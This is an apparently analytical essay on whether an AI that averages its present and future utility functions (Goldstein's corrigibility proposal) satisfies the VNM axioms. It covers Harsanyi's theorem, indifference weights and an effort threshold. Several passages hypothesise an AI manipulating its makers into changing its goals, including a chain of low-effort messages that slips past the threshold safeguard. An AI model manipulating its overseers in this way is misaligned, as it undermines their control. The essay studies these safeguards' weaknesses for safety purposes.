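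*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) divides states in a similar way, into the AI's goal and everything else. Hudson calls a goal "basic" if its rewards don't depend on which goal the AI has. Maximising paperclips and maximising staples are both basic, but their aggregate is not, since it gives 2750 and 500 to histories that can match in everything except the AI's goal. An aggregating agent therefore cares directly about which utility function it will have, as well as about what that function will lead it to do.

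The components may also care about future utility functions, as when a solemn man wishes he were more frivolous. A utility function would then take utility functions as inputs, including itself, which might make its definition regress forever. Hudson describes the same regress for reward functions and suggests using the physical form of the goal as the input. For an AI, the outcome could record the contents of the file that stores its utility function. The file is part of the world, so a component utility can depend on it without circularity.

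None of this requires an unusual notion of outcome. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, assigns utilities to whole trajectories, and a trajectory that covers the AI's memory already includes its changes of goal. Whether the axioms still rule anything out when outcomes are this detailed is a separate question.

When the same result is worth more in some circumstances than in others, economists can also keep physical results as the prizes and use a different utility function in each state of the world. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* gives the theorem for this method. The method suits an agent that cannot affect which state it is in, but not one that is choosing its next utility function. The theorem allows a different constant to be added to the utilities in each state, because every option gains equally. But when an agent picks its own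 state, a constant added in only one state can change its choice, as the zero point of the staple function did. With enriched outcomes, the same constant must be added to all of them, so comparisons between states keep their meaning.

### How finely to divide the states

Including the agent's utility functions doesn't settle how much else to include. As in the trip to see *Washington*, two people can agree on a plan under a vague description and reject it under a more detailed one. Hild's *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* shows that, outside some exceptional cases, every rule that pools utilities separately from beliefs is unstable in this way. Under one further condition, the group's verdict on a pair of options reverses endlessly as the description gets finer. *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse 2003) notes that this can happen even when each member's own preferences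 stay the same as detail is added.

The axioms don't rule out disagreement between the group's rankings at different levels of detail, because at each level the group has one aggregated function and one coherent ranking.

In Pettigrew's adoption case, adding the temperament of the child, Sophie, turns a 2–1 win for adopting into a 0–1 loss because of a slip in the draft's probabilities.

In the example, the parent's beliefs about Sophie change after five years and again after ten, and the parent's tastes change with them. Becoming Sophie's parent always has an expected utility of 2. At some points, though, that 2 consists of a utility of 6 for the temperament that seems 75% likely and −10 for the other. With equal weights for the present self, the five-year self and the ten-year self, the detailed states fall into three groups:

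| The parent after ten years | Aggregated utility | Chance in the draft | Chance implied by the parent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of Sophie's temperament, and right | 10/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Certain of it, and wrong | −8/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 75% confident, having earlier leaned the other way | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Adopting scores 0 with the draft's chances. But Pettigrew also stipulates that the parent's present beliefs agree with those the parent expects to have later, so the parent can't think there is a one-in-three chance of ending up certain and wrong. With the chances in the last column, adopting scores 2, the same as under the vague description.

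The agreement holds whenever each later self gets its beliefs by learning from evidence, knows its own tastes, and has the same weight in every state. Under the first two conditions, what the parent now expects a later self to expect from adoption equals what the parent now expects that self to get from it. Adding detail doesn't change this value, and because the weights are constant, it doesn't change the weighted average either. Pettigrew says the instability is widespread because a certain match between beliefs usually fails in individual states. But that match is sufficient for agreement, not necessary, because differences between states can cancel out.

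Weights that vary between states can bring the instability back. Suppose that whenever the ten-year self is certain, the five-year self, with its extreme tastes, gets no weight and the other two selves get half each. The states where the parent is certain and correct then score 2 instead of 10/3, so adopting scores 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 under the detailed description. Adopting still scores 2 under the vague description, because every self gives it 2. An alternative worth 1.5 would therefore beat adopting under the detailed description but lose to it under the vague one. Pettigrew's proposal to give less weight to extreme selves could produce weights like these. Retraining an AI so that its beliefs change along with its goals, without any new evidence, can also cause the instability, because its successive selves then disagree like two separate people.

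Pettigrew's remedy is again to describe outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change any self's utilities. For a person who only ever cares about their own pleasure and pain, the description must cover those but can leave out the number of stars in the universe and Mozart's height. If we divide such an outcome further, each self assigns the same utility to every piece, so the aggregate doesn't change, provided the weights don't depend on the extra detail either.

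This solves the problem when someone can list the selves in advance. But Goldstein wants an AI that accepts arbitrary changes to its goals, and nobody can list everything an arbitrary utility function might value. For such an AI, only the complete history is guaranteed to be a fine enough description.

### Weights that depend on probabilities

A designer might think that a self which will probably never exist should have little weight. This sounds reasonable but breaks the independence axiom.

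Suppose an agent faces two outcomes. In "stay" it keeps its present utility function, and in "change" it acquires a new one. The present self values them at 10 and 0, and the new self values them at 0 and 10. Let p be the probability of change, and let the new self's weight be half of p. The present self's weight is then 1 − p/2, which gives:

U(stay) = 10(1 − p/2) = 10 − 5p

U(change) = 10 × p/2 = 5p

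V = (1 − p)(10 − 5p) + p × 5p = 10 − 15p + 10p²

The squared term appears because the probability enters twice, in the weights and again in the expectation. The lottery is worth 5 at both p = 0.5 and p = 1, so the agent is indifferent between an even chance of change and certain change. An even mixture of these two lotteries has p = 0.75. By independence it should also be worth 5, but it is worth 4.375. The agent would give up as much as 0.625 utils to avoid a coin flip between two lotteries it considers equally good.

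The other three axioms still hold, since V gives each lottery a number that changes smoothly with p. The failure is the opposite of the one Garrabrant allows. His agent sometimes prefers a lottery to each of its outcomes, while this one ranks the lottery at p = 0.75 below both stay (worth 10 when certain) and change (worth 5).

If the weights depend only on the outcome, this problem does not arise. In stay, the present and future selves share one utility function and both assign 10. In change, equal weights give 5. If change has probability p, the value is 10 − 5p, which is linear in p.

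| Probability of change | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability also affects the weights | 5 | 4.375 | 5 |
| Probability affects only the expectation | 7.5 | 6.25 | 5 |

Goldstein's informal explanation could lead a reader to the faulty version, because he says the aggregated function is built from the agent's possible utility functions and information about "how probable each action makes each utility function". His formal definition avoids the mistake because the weight α(s,i) depends only on the state and the time, and the probability P(s | A) enters once, when he takes the expectation.

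The same ambiguity affects a commenter's summary of the proposal, which Goldstein accepted. In that summary, the agent has a probability distribution over what humans will ask for and maximises a combination of the utility functions it anticipates. If the agent can't influence what people ask for, those probabilities are constants, and using them as weights does no harm. But an agent deciding whether to let people change its goals is choosing between options with different probabilities of change, so the two versions differ in the very cases the proposal is meant for.

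### Weights tuned for indifference

Goldstein also considers choosing the weights so that the AI is indifferent to a change of goals. It would then have no reason to manipulate its makers into offering one. He takes the idea from the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* by Nate Soares and colleagues, who tried to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button.

In the paperclip case, let λ be the weight of the present self in the staple state. Keeping the paperclip function scores 1000 whatever λ is, because both selves agree. Indifference therefore requires:

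500λ + 5000(1 − λ) = 1000

The solution is λ = 8/9, which Goldstein gives as .88. If each staple is worth 100 utils instead of 10, the future self's score rises to 50,000 and λ has to be 98/99.

Using different weights for different staple functions is compatible with the axioms. Each function belongs to a different outcome, so each outcome still has one number, which in this case is always 1000.

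The difficulty is that the 1000 is the value of the alternative, which can change. If the AI could make only 400 more paperclips by keeping its function, keeping would be worth 900, and indifference would require λ = 41/45, or about 0.911. If the designers adjust λ for each choice, the AI is indifferent between switching and a future with 1000 paperclips, and also between switching and a future with 900. By transitivity it should be indifferent between 1000 paperclips and 900, but it prefers 1000, so its preferences across the choices are incoherent even though each choice looks coherent on its own. It would swap the better future for the switch, and then the switch for the worse future, without objecting to either trade.

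A chance of failure creates a similar problem. Suppose each action leads to the wrong state with probability ε, and use the scores Goldstein gives for mishaps. If the AI tries to switch and fails, both selves score the result at 500. If it tries to keep its function and fails, the present self gives 500 and the staple self gives 0. The two actions are equally good when:

(1 − ε) × 1000 + ε × 500λ = ε × 500 + (1 − ε)(5000 − 4500λ)

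Solving for λ gives:

λ = (4000 − 3500ε) / (4500 − 4000ε)

The λ that produces indifference is 8/9 when ε is 0, about 0.890 when ε is 0.1, and 0.9 when ε is 0.5. The differences are small, but no single weight produces indifference at every ε. With λ fixed at 8/9 and ε at 0.1, keeping scores about 944 and switching scores 950, so the AI would mildly favour switching. Adjusting λ to ε would remove that preference, but the weight would then depend on a probability, which can break independence.

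This seems to conflict with Goldstein's Theorem 1, a general formula for the weight that produces indifference. In the theorem, a is the value of the paperclip state, b is the present self's value for the staple state, and c is the future self's value for the staple state. The required weight is:

λ = (X − c) / (b − c)

X equals *a* times a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the paperclip state if the agent keeps minus its probability if the agent switches. The denominator is the probability of the staple state if the agent switches minus its probability if the agent keeps. If these are the only two states, their probabilities sum to 1, so the two differences are equal and X = *a*. The probabilities cancel, leaving (1000 − 5000)/(500 − 5000) = 8/9 for every ε.

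The two results differ because Theorem 1 assumes that a state has the same value whichever action led to it, and Goldstein's example breaks this assumption. The paperclip state is worth 1000 if the AI tried to keep its function and 500 if it tried to switch, and the staple self values the staple state at 0 or 5000, depending on the action. Once the scores for the mishaps are corrected to match those of the successes, the theorem applies to the example. At λ = 8/9 both states are worth 1000, so every lottery over them is also worth 1000, and the axioms hold trivially.

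A third state makes the probabilities matter again. Suppose switching has a 10% chance of crashing the AI, with a value of 0, and keeping is safe. For the AI to be indifferent, a successful switch has to be worth 1000/0.9, or about 1111, which requires λ to be about 0.864. With λ at 8/9, the AI would score the risky switch at 900 and decline it. A designer can use a fixed weight to make the AI indifferent between the two goals, and it will then avoid dangerous ways of changing them. To make it indifferent between the actions, the designer would have to change the weight whenever the risk changed.

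### The effort threshold

Goldstein's other safeguard against manipulation doesn't touch the weights. It switches between two ways of evaluating an action A, according to the effort E(A) that the action takes:

- If E(A) is below a threshold t, the AI uses the aggregated value V_G(A).
- If E(A) is t or more, it uses the ordinary value V(A), based only on its present utility function.

The AI considers its future utility function when deciding whether to accept an offer from its makers, because accepting takes little effort. Manipulating them into making the offer takes a lot of effort, so for that decision it considers only its current utility function. Goldstein suggests measuring effort by the amount of computation or the number of basic actions, but calls both ideas sketchy.

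For a single choice between actions whose effort is known, the rule satisfies the axioms. Each outcome includes the action and its effort, so it has one value, either aggregated or ordinary. Goldstein observes that an action's value jumps at the threshold, and he offers a smoother rule that blends V_G and V. The continuity axiom doesn't require this smoothing. It concerns small changes in probability, not in effort, so two outcomes that differ by a single computation can have very different utilities.

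Uncertain effort is more of a problem, since an AI that sets out to persuade someone may not know how long it will take. Suppose t is 5, and accepting an offer and carrying on with paperclips each take 2 units of effort. Accepting is worth 2750 by the aggregate and 500 by present utilities, while carrying on is worth 1000 by both. Both options are below the threshold, so the AI uses the aggregate and prefers accepting. Now suppose each option is mixed evenly with manipulation, which takes 10 units and is worth 500. If the AI compares its average effort with the threshold, both mixtures average 6 units, so it uses its present utilities for both. The mixture with accepting then scores 500 and the one with carrying on scores 750, which reverses the preference and violates independence. If the AI instead applied the threshold to the effort it actually spends in each outcome, the scores would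 be 1625 and 750, and it would still prefer the mixture with accepting.

Goldstein acknowledges that chains of actions raise another problem. Suppose the AI can send three messages, at 2 units each, that manipulate its makers into raising its utility to 10 utils per paperclip. The result is worth 500 by present utilities and 2750 by the aggregate, as it was when the AI rewrote its own function. If the plan counts as one action, it takes 6 units, which is over the threshold, so it scores 500 and the AI carries on as before, which scores 1000. But if the AI considers the messages one at a time, each is under the threshold, and it sends all three to reach a result it now values at 2750.

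Goldstein describes this as a violation of the package principle. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states the principle for bets: an agent that ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for the pair. The VNM axioms don't include this principle, so an agent whose utility rises ever more slowly with money can satisfy all four and still pay less for two bets together than the sum of what it would pay for each alone. The conflict with the theorem arises because the same history, with the same three messages and the same ending, gets a value of 500 or 2750 depending on how someone divides it into actions.

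He proposes giving each time its own threshold and judging a plan against their sum. If each of the three messages has a threshold of 5, the plan's threshold is 15. The plan takes only 6 units, so it gets the same verdict as its steps, which is to go ahead with the manipulation. The proposal can also pass a plan when one of its steps fails. A plan whose steps take 1, 1 and 9 units totals 11 and passes as low effort, although its last step exceeds the threshold for its own time.

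A single threshold for the total effort in a history would give each history one value, however the history was divided. But an AI that runs for long enough will exceed any fixed total through ordinary work. From then on, it would judge every offer by its present utility function, even offers that take no effort to accept. The designers could count only the effort that goes towards changing the utility function, but they would have to work out how much of the AI's effort produced a particular result. Goldstein chose to measure the effort of actions instead, because an AI could change its utility function as a side effect of something else.

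## Weighted sums and the alternatives to them

The proof that an aggregating agent satisfies the axioms at a single moment requires only that the agent assign one number to each outcome. An agent that multiplied its two selves' utilities in each outcome, or took the larger, would also satisfy the axioms, so averaging needs a separate defence. The best-known defence comes from welfare economics. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) argues for adding up the utilities of different people.

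### Harsanyi's theorem

With selves in place of people, the theorem has three premises:

- Every self's preferences between lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The aggregate's preferences satisfy them too.
- Whenever every self is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregate. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

It follows that the aggregate's utility function is a weighted sum of the selves' functions plus a constant:

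U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o) + c

The selves can differ in their tastes, or in how steeply they discount the future, but they must all accept the same probabilities.

A proof for two selves is short. If two lotteries both have an expected utility of 0.3 for the first self and 0.5 for the second, both selves are indifferent between them, so the aggregate must be too, however much the lotteries differ in other ways. Each pair of expected utilities (x, y) therefore has a single aggregated value, F(x, y). Now take three outcomes worth (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two selves, and call their aggregated values c, c + a and c + b. A lottery with chance x of the second outcome, chance y of the third and the remaining chance of the first is worth exactly x and y to the selves. Because the aggregate obeys the VNM axioms, its value for this lottery is an expectation:

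F(x, y) = x(c + a) + y(c + b) + (1 − x − y)c = c + ax + by

By Pareto indifference, every other lottery worth (x, y) to the selves has the same value. The weights are a and b.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how the result rules out any preference for equality. Suppose the aggregate is indifferent between an outcome worth (20, 0) and one worth (0, 20). By independence, a fair coin toss between them is just as good as either. Each self expects 10 from the toss, so by Pareto indifference it is also just as good as a certain (10, 10). The aggregate must then be indifferent between an equal division and giving everything to one self.

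The theorem does not determine the weights or their signs. Danan and colleagues state in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Pareto indifference allows negative weights. The function u₁ − u₂ satisfies it, yet if the two selves prefer A to B by 1 and 3 units, the function ranks B above A. To exclude negative weights, the aggregate must rank A at least as high as B whenever every self does. To make every weight positive, it must also rank A strictly higher if at least one of those selves strictly prefers A, which is the condition in Segal's *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*. Neither condition makes the weights equal, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) acknowledge about their own defence of Harsanyi. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the utility function it multiplies, although Nebel reports that the philosopher John Broome thinks we compare the scales by judging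 how much each person's benefits count.

Harsanyi's sum uses the numbers that represent a self's choices between lotteries, which might not match the strengths of desire that Pettigrew wants to combine. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that if someone ranks options by a classical utilitarian sum, and the ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and the Pareto condition, then the utilities in the sum must be VNM utilities. A designer who adds up strengths of desire on some other scale will therefore violate either the VNM axioms or the Pareto condition.

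The theorem assumes a fixed list of selves, which is a bigger problem for Goldstein. As we saw, Goldstein's aggregate scores 500 paperclips and 500 staples at 2750 if the AI took on the staple function, but at 500 if it kept its old function and a neighbouring factory made the staples. Both selves are indifferent between these histories, because each counts only its favourite item. The aggregate scores the first history higher, so it violates Pareto indifference across the AI's possible selves even though it satisfies the VNM axioms.

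An aggregate that met Harsanyi's condition would give the staple self the same weight whether or not that self ever existed. Both histories would then score 2750. An AI using this aggregate would value staples from the outset and start making them without waiting for anyone to change its utility function. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore a good argument for averaging when the same selves will exist whatever the agent does, but it doesn't support Goldstein's version, in which the agent's choice determines which selves count.

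### One agent with several values

Harsanyi assumes that the aggregate is already coherent. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 LessWrong post, presents a result without that assumption and credits it to Stuart Armstrong. An agent with several competing values, such as its own welfare, its family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, chooses a policy, which specifies what it will do after every possible sequence of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy offers a higher expectation of one value without a lower expectation of another. According to the theorem, if the agent can randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the values, with no negative weights.

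The proof is geometric. With two values, each policy is a point on a graph whose coordinates are the expected amounts of each value. Randomising between two policies gives every point on the line between them, so the available points form a convex shape. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

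In practice, this means trading one value for another at a consistent rate. Suppose an agent gives up 3 units of its present self's utility to gain 2 for its future self, but on another occasion refuses to give up 1 unit for the same gain. Had it refused the first trade and accepted the second, its future self would have been just as well off and its present self 2 units better off.

Commenters on the post objected that an agent can always pick a Pareto-optimal option without using the same weights each time. In one example, two people share the cost of a lottery ticket for an exotic pet. Compared with buying nothing, one ticket gains the first person 0.025 units of utility and the second 0.24, while another ticket gains them 0.005 and 0.86. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule multiplies the two gains and so favours the first ticket, by 0.006 to 0.0043. A weighted sum would favour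 that ticket only if the first person's utility counted more than 31 times as much as the second's. If a ticket appears for an animal the first person badly wants, that person loses the bargaining power that came from indifference, and the implied weights change.

The post's author replied that the agent should apply the rule to its whole policy, given how likely it thinks it is to face each set of options, so that one set of weights covers them all. The objector answered that a different forecast would produce different weights, and that using Nash's rule to find the weights means making the decision before using the weighted sum. An addendum to the post also concedes, with credit to Wei Dai and others, that the weights worth adopting depend on the agent's beliefs, so a policy that looks optimal today may not have looked optimal yesterday. None of this refutes the theorem, but an agent that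 expects its beliefs to change can't determine its weights from the theorem alone.

The theorem also permits some behaviour that the VNM axioms forbid. Suppose two outcomes are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to an agent's two selves. A coin flip between them is worth (0.5, 0.5). The flip is Pareto optimal because no available option is better for one self without being worse for the other. It also maximises the equally weighted sum, but only in a tie with both outcomes. An agent that insists on flipping the coin violates independence without making a choice that both selves would want to change.

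### Adding or multiplying

One rule that favours the coin flip multiplies the selves' expected utilities. It differs from multiplying their utilities in each outcome and then taking the expectation:

| Rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Coin flip between them | (0.4, 0.4) for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product of the expected utilities | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
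| Expectation of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Under the product of expected utilities, the first two outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), tie at 0. Independence therefore requires them to tie after each is mixed evenly with (1, 0). But the first mixture is still (1, 0), which scores 0, while the second is the coin flip, which scores 0.25.

Ranking options by their expected product satisfies all four axioms because each outcome has one number. But it ranks a certain (0.4, 0.4) above the coin flip, even though both selves prefer the flip, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Coherence therefore doesn't require a weighted sum, but a weighted sum is the only coherent way to combine a fixed set of selves that also respects their unanimous preferences.

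Garrabrant gives up independence instead. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, he ranks lotteries by a geometric average of expected utilities, which for two equally weighted selves gives the same ranking as the product. A practical advantage is that multiplying one self's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so it can't change the agent's choice between futures that contain that self. The choice can still depend on where each self's zero point is set.

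His main argument is about fairness. Alice and Bob, a married couple, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because his preference is stronger they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

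These utilities fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without California, the couple prefers Boston, which scores 0.18 to Atlanta's 0.12. With an 80% chance of California, Atlanta as the fallback scores 0.36 × 0.84 ≈ 0.302, and Boston as the fallback scores 0.30 × 0.92 = 0.276. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference.

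Someone might try to exploit them by waiting until Bob fails to get the job and then offering to switch them to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because they are updateless, meaning they stick to the plan they would have made before learning how things turned out. Under that plan, Bob gives way in this future because he did so well in the others. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that an agent that violates the axiom need not be exploitable.

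One commenter thinks the couple can keep independence if the outcomes record whether Bob got an offer. Moving to Atlanta after missing out on California could then have a different utility from moving there when California was never a possibility. With the numbers above, the outcomes would also have to record the chance of an offer, because the couple fall back on Atlanta only if that chance was more than 25%. At 10%, Boston scores higher, 0.192 to 0.160. Recording the chance would make the couple's preferences coherent, but it would also mean accepting Garrabrant's point that they care about what might have happened.

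### Fairness between selves

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi. Segal illustrates it with one kidney and two patients, each of whom has a utility of 1 for receiving it and 0 for not. The total utility is 1 whether the kidney goes to the first patient, goes to the second, or is assigned by a coin toss. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both patients a fair chance.

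The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more finely, as with the mother who has one treat for two children. *Fairness and risk attitudes* partly accepts this reply but notes that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. Harsanyi's theorem raises another difficulty because it assumes Pareto indifference. If the patients care only about getting the kidney, both are indifferent between "the first patient gets it after a fair toss" and "the first patient gets it because the doctor chose so". A doctor who prefers the first outcome can satisfy the VNM axioms but violates Pareto indifference. Redescribing the outcomes therefore preserves the weighted sum only if the patients themselves care about fairness.

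*Fairness and risk attitudes* also considers dropping expected utility for the individuals. If each patient valued a 50% chance of the kidney at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the coin toss would have a total value of 1.2, higher than either alternative. The doctor could then add up the patients' values and still prefer the toss, but neither the patients nor the doctor would satisfy independence.

Another objection is that a guaranteed (10, 10) seems better than (20, 0). *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post about combining people's values in an AI, replies that our intuitions about sharing goods don't carry over to sharing utility. An extra £1000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and their utilities already reflect that. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about equality, but not to Diamond's, which depends on the chances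 each patient gets.

Diamond's objection is weaker when the patients are possible selves of one agent. If Aneri chooses conservation work without tossing a coin, her police self never exists, and it's hard to see who has been denied a fair chance. The objection is more plausible for someone dividing money between youth and retirement, since both selves will exist. Even then, most people would rather split the money than toss a coin for all of it.

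### Pettigrew's argument from distance

Pettigrew defends averaging without relying on lotteries or unanimous preferences. His principle of minimal mutilation is that an aggregate should be no further from the attitudes it combines than it has to be. In his example, three friends assign utilities to the cinema and to darts:

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 |

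Suppose someone proposes (6, 1) as the group's utilities. Changing the proposal to (6, 4) brings it closer to all three friends' utilities. Its squared distance falls from 34 to 13 for Omar, from 68 to 29 for Pepijn, and from 4 to 1 for Quentin. On a graph, the weighted averages of the friends' utilities fill the triangle between them, which contains (6, 4) but not (6, 1). Pettigrew uses a theorem, which goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that a point can be moved closer to all three corners at once exactly when it is outside the triangle.

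The theorem requires straight-line distance, which Pettigrew derives from five conditions. Four of them make distance depend on the size of the disagreement about each item and ignore items on which people agree. The fifth is that if two people rank a pair of options the same way, and one of them swaps the utilities she assigns to the pair, the distance between the two people must grow. This excludes measuring distance by adding up the gaps between their utilities. If one person assigns 10 and 9 to two options and another assigns 2 and 1, the gaps add up to 16. After the first person swaps, the gaps are 7 and 9, which also add up to 16. The sum of the squared gaps grows from 128 to 130. Someone who measures disagreement by the total gap will find the fifth condition less obvious than Pettigrew does.

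Pettigrew also considers objections to averaging probabilities, because the same argument would support averaging those too. One objection is that two people may each treat a pair of events as probabilistically independent, while the events are not independent under the average of their probabilities. Pettigrew replies that judging events to be independent is different from treating them as probabilistically independent. Suppose you know that a coin has either a 10% or a 90% chance of heads on every toss, and you consider both equally likely. You know the tosses don't influence each other, yet seeing one head should raise your probability of another from 50% to 82%, because it is evidence that the coin's chance of heads is 90%.

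The argument from distance is persuasive for a fixed group, where one set of weights applies to every outcome. But Pettigrew's decision rule allows different weights in different states. Suppose a rule takes the geometric mean of two selves' utilities in each state (the square root of their product). If the utilities are 4 and 9, the geometric mean is 6, which is also a weighted average with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If they are 1 and 9, it is 3, a weighted average with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The rule therefore counts as averaging with variable weights. Unless something else restricts the weights, requiring an average excludes only numbers outside the range of the selves' utilities.

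### Selves with different beliefs

So far the selves have agreed on the probabilities, as VNM lotteries require. If they disagree, coherence and unanimity can conflict even for a fixed set of selves.

Suppose an agent has two equally weighted selves. The paperclip self's utility is the number of paperclips, and it thinks rain is 80% likely tomorrow. The staple self's utility is the number of staples, and it thinks rain is 20% likely. The agent can split its steel to make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or it can wait and make 90 paperclips if it rains and 90 staples if it doesn't. Each self thinks the weather will probably favour it and expects 0.8 × 90 = 72 of its item from waiting, so both prefer waiting to splitting. But the average utility of waiting is 45 whether it rains or not, and the average utility of splitting is 50. An agent that maximizes average utility will therefore split the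 steel, whatever probability it gives to rain.

Different weights wouldn't solve the general problem. Consider a ticket that pays 100 paperclips if it rains. The paperclip self finds it just as good as 80 paperclips for certain, and the staple self doesn't care which they get. To respect their shared indifference, the aggregate must give rain a probability of 80%. Now consider a ticket that pays 100 staples if it rains. The staple self finds it just as good as 20 staples for certain, and the paperclip self doesn't care, so the aggregate must give rain a probability of 20%. It can't do both unless one self has no weight.

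Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published a general result of this kind in 1979. They showed that if a group combines its members' beliefs separately from their utilities, and keeps any probabilities they all share, it will sometimes override a unanimous preference unless one member dictates. Mongin's theorem makes no assumption about how the group combines beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the problem as a clash between judging prospects before and after the uncertainty is resolved. They consider it essentially the same problem as the failure of Harsanyi's theorem to extend to cases without agreed probabilities.

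Averaging the selves' expected values would respect their agreement to wait. But it would in effect give the paperclip self four times as much weight as the staple self if it rains, and a quarter as much if it doesn't. The agent would then value paperclips more if it rains than if it doesn't, although neither self does.

Pettigrew avoids this problem by using only the agent's present beliefs. Every self's utilities are then paired with the same probabilities, so a weighted sum is coherent again, and it respects any agreement the selves would still reach if they all adopted those beliefs. They would no longer agree to wait, because if rain is 80% likely, waiting gives the staple self only 18 staples on average, and it would rather split the steel.

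This sacrifices unanimity as the selves see it, but unanimity can be superficial, as it was when Isaak and Jeremy both preferred Silvio's. It can also hide evidence. In another of Pettigrew's examples, two historians, Khalid and Lana, work in different archives. Each has found one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Each doubts that the other document exists, so both think the theory improbable, even though their combined evidence proves it. A group that deferred to their agreement would get the answer wrong. Pettigrew concludes that we should combine people's reasons before their verdicts, though he admits that this won't persuade anyone who treats beliefs and utilities as mere summaries of preferences.

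His solution works well when later selves will differ only because they have learned more, but less well when the present self's beliefs need correcting. Suppose engineers plan to change both an AI's goals and its mistaken estimate of some danger. When deciding whether to accept the change, the AI would give some weight to its future goals but would judge the consequences entirely by its mistaken estimate. It would defer to the new estimate only if it already regarded the engineers' correction as evidence, and averaging its utilities doesn't ensure that.

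## Adding up utility step by step

Goldstein averages several selves' evaluations of a whole history, whereas reinforcement learning systems usually add up the values of its individual steps. Ranking options by the expected value of this sum satisfies the VNM axioms. But the axioms don't require utility to be such a sum, and a designer can't build one by measuring utilities on single choices and adding them.

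Showing that an agent that adds up utility step by step is coherent in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense requires no new proof. If every step has a utility, every finite history has a total, so an agent that ranks lotteries by their expected total is ranking them by the expectation of a function on histories. The same argument holds if later steps are discounted, though the function is different.

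If a history never ends, its total may not exist. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the running totals of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected total is never smaller. This works even when totals grow forever, since a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually stays ahead. But suppose one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, with both patterns continuing forever. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. The lead changes at every step, so neither policy is at least as good as the other, and the ranking of policies is incomplete. A constant discount fixes this. At 0.9 per step, the totals converge to about 9.53 and 9.47, so the first policy ranks higher.

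### Utilities measured on single bets

In *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, Megiddo (2023) argues against adding up utility. His example is a choice between $400 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of $1000 or nothing. If $1000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of ½, and someone who prefers the $400 gives it a utility α above ½.

If they choose twice and the utilities simply add, two sure payments are worth 2α, one of each is worth α + ½, and two gambles are worth 1. Two sure payments have the highest total because α > ½. By the same reasoning, they would choose the sure payment every time in a series of a thousand choices.

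This ignores that the money accumulates. Someone who already has $1000 may feel differently about the next gamble. Megiddo works through the case of a person whose utility for total winnings of x dollars is ln(1 + x).

- If they take the first $400, a second sure payment brings them to $800, with a utility of 6.686. Gambling instead would leave them with $1400 or $400, which averages 6.619. They take the sure payment again.
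- If they gamble first and lose, they take the sure payment next and end up with $400, worth 5.994.
- If they gamble first and win, a sure payment brings them to $1400, worth 7.245. A second gamble leads to $2000 or $1000, which averages 7.255, so they gamble again.

Starting with the gamble is therefore worth the average of 5.994 and 7.255, which Megiddo gives as 6.624. The best plan is to take the sure payment twice, which is worth 6.686.

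Adding the single-bet utilities leads to the same plan, but for a bad reason, and it leads to the wrong choice after a win. To this person, the gamble is worth about $31 when they have nothing and about $414 when they have just won $1000. Adding also gives the wrong value for the plan. Adding 5.994 twice gives 11.988, which is the utility of $160,800, because adding logarithms multiplies the amounts inside them.

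Megiddo's conclusion that utility cannot be additive is too strong. As he points out, past winnings make no difference if utility is a straight-line function of money. He also defines a conditional utility, the amount by which a payment raises the utility of the total. The first $400 adds 5.994 and the second adds 0.692, which sum to 6.686, the utility of $800. Utilities can therefore be added if the second payment's utility is calculated given the first.

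Some preferences are additive without this adjustment. A person who has to spend each prize on dinner the same evening might care about the two evenings separately. We would have to ask about pairs of evenings to find out, since their choices about a single evening are compatible with either answer.

### Whether repetition makes a gamble safe

Megiddo has another argument against adding up utility step by step. On average, n gambles pay $500n, and the probability that they pay more than $400n approaches 1 as n grows. He infers that with enough repetitions, anyone would choose the gamble every time.

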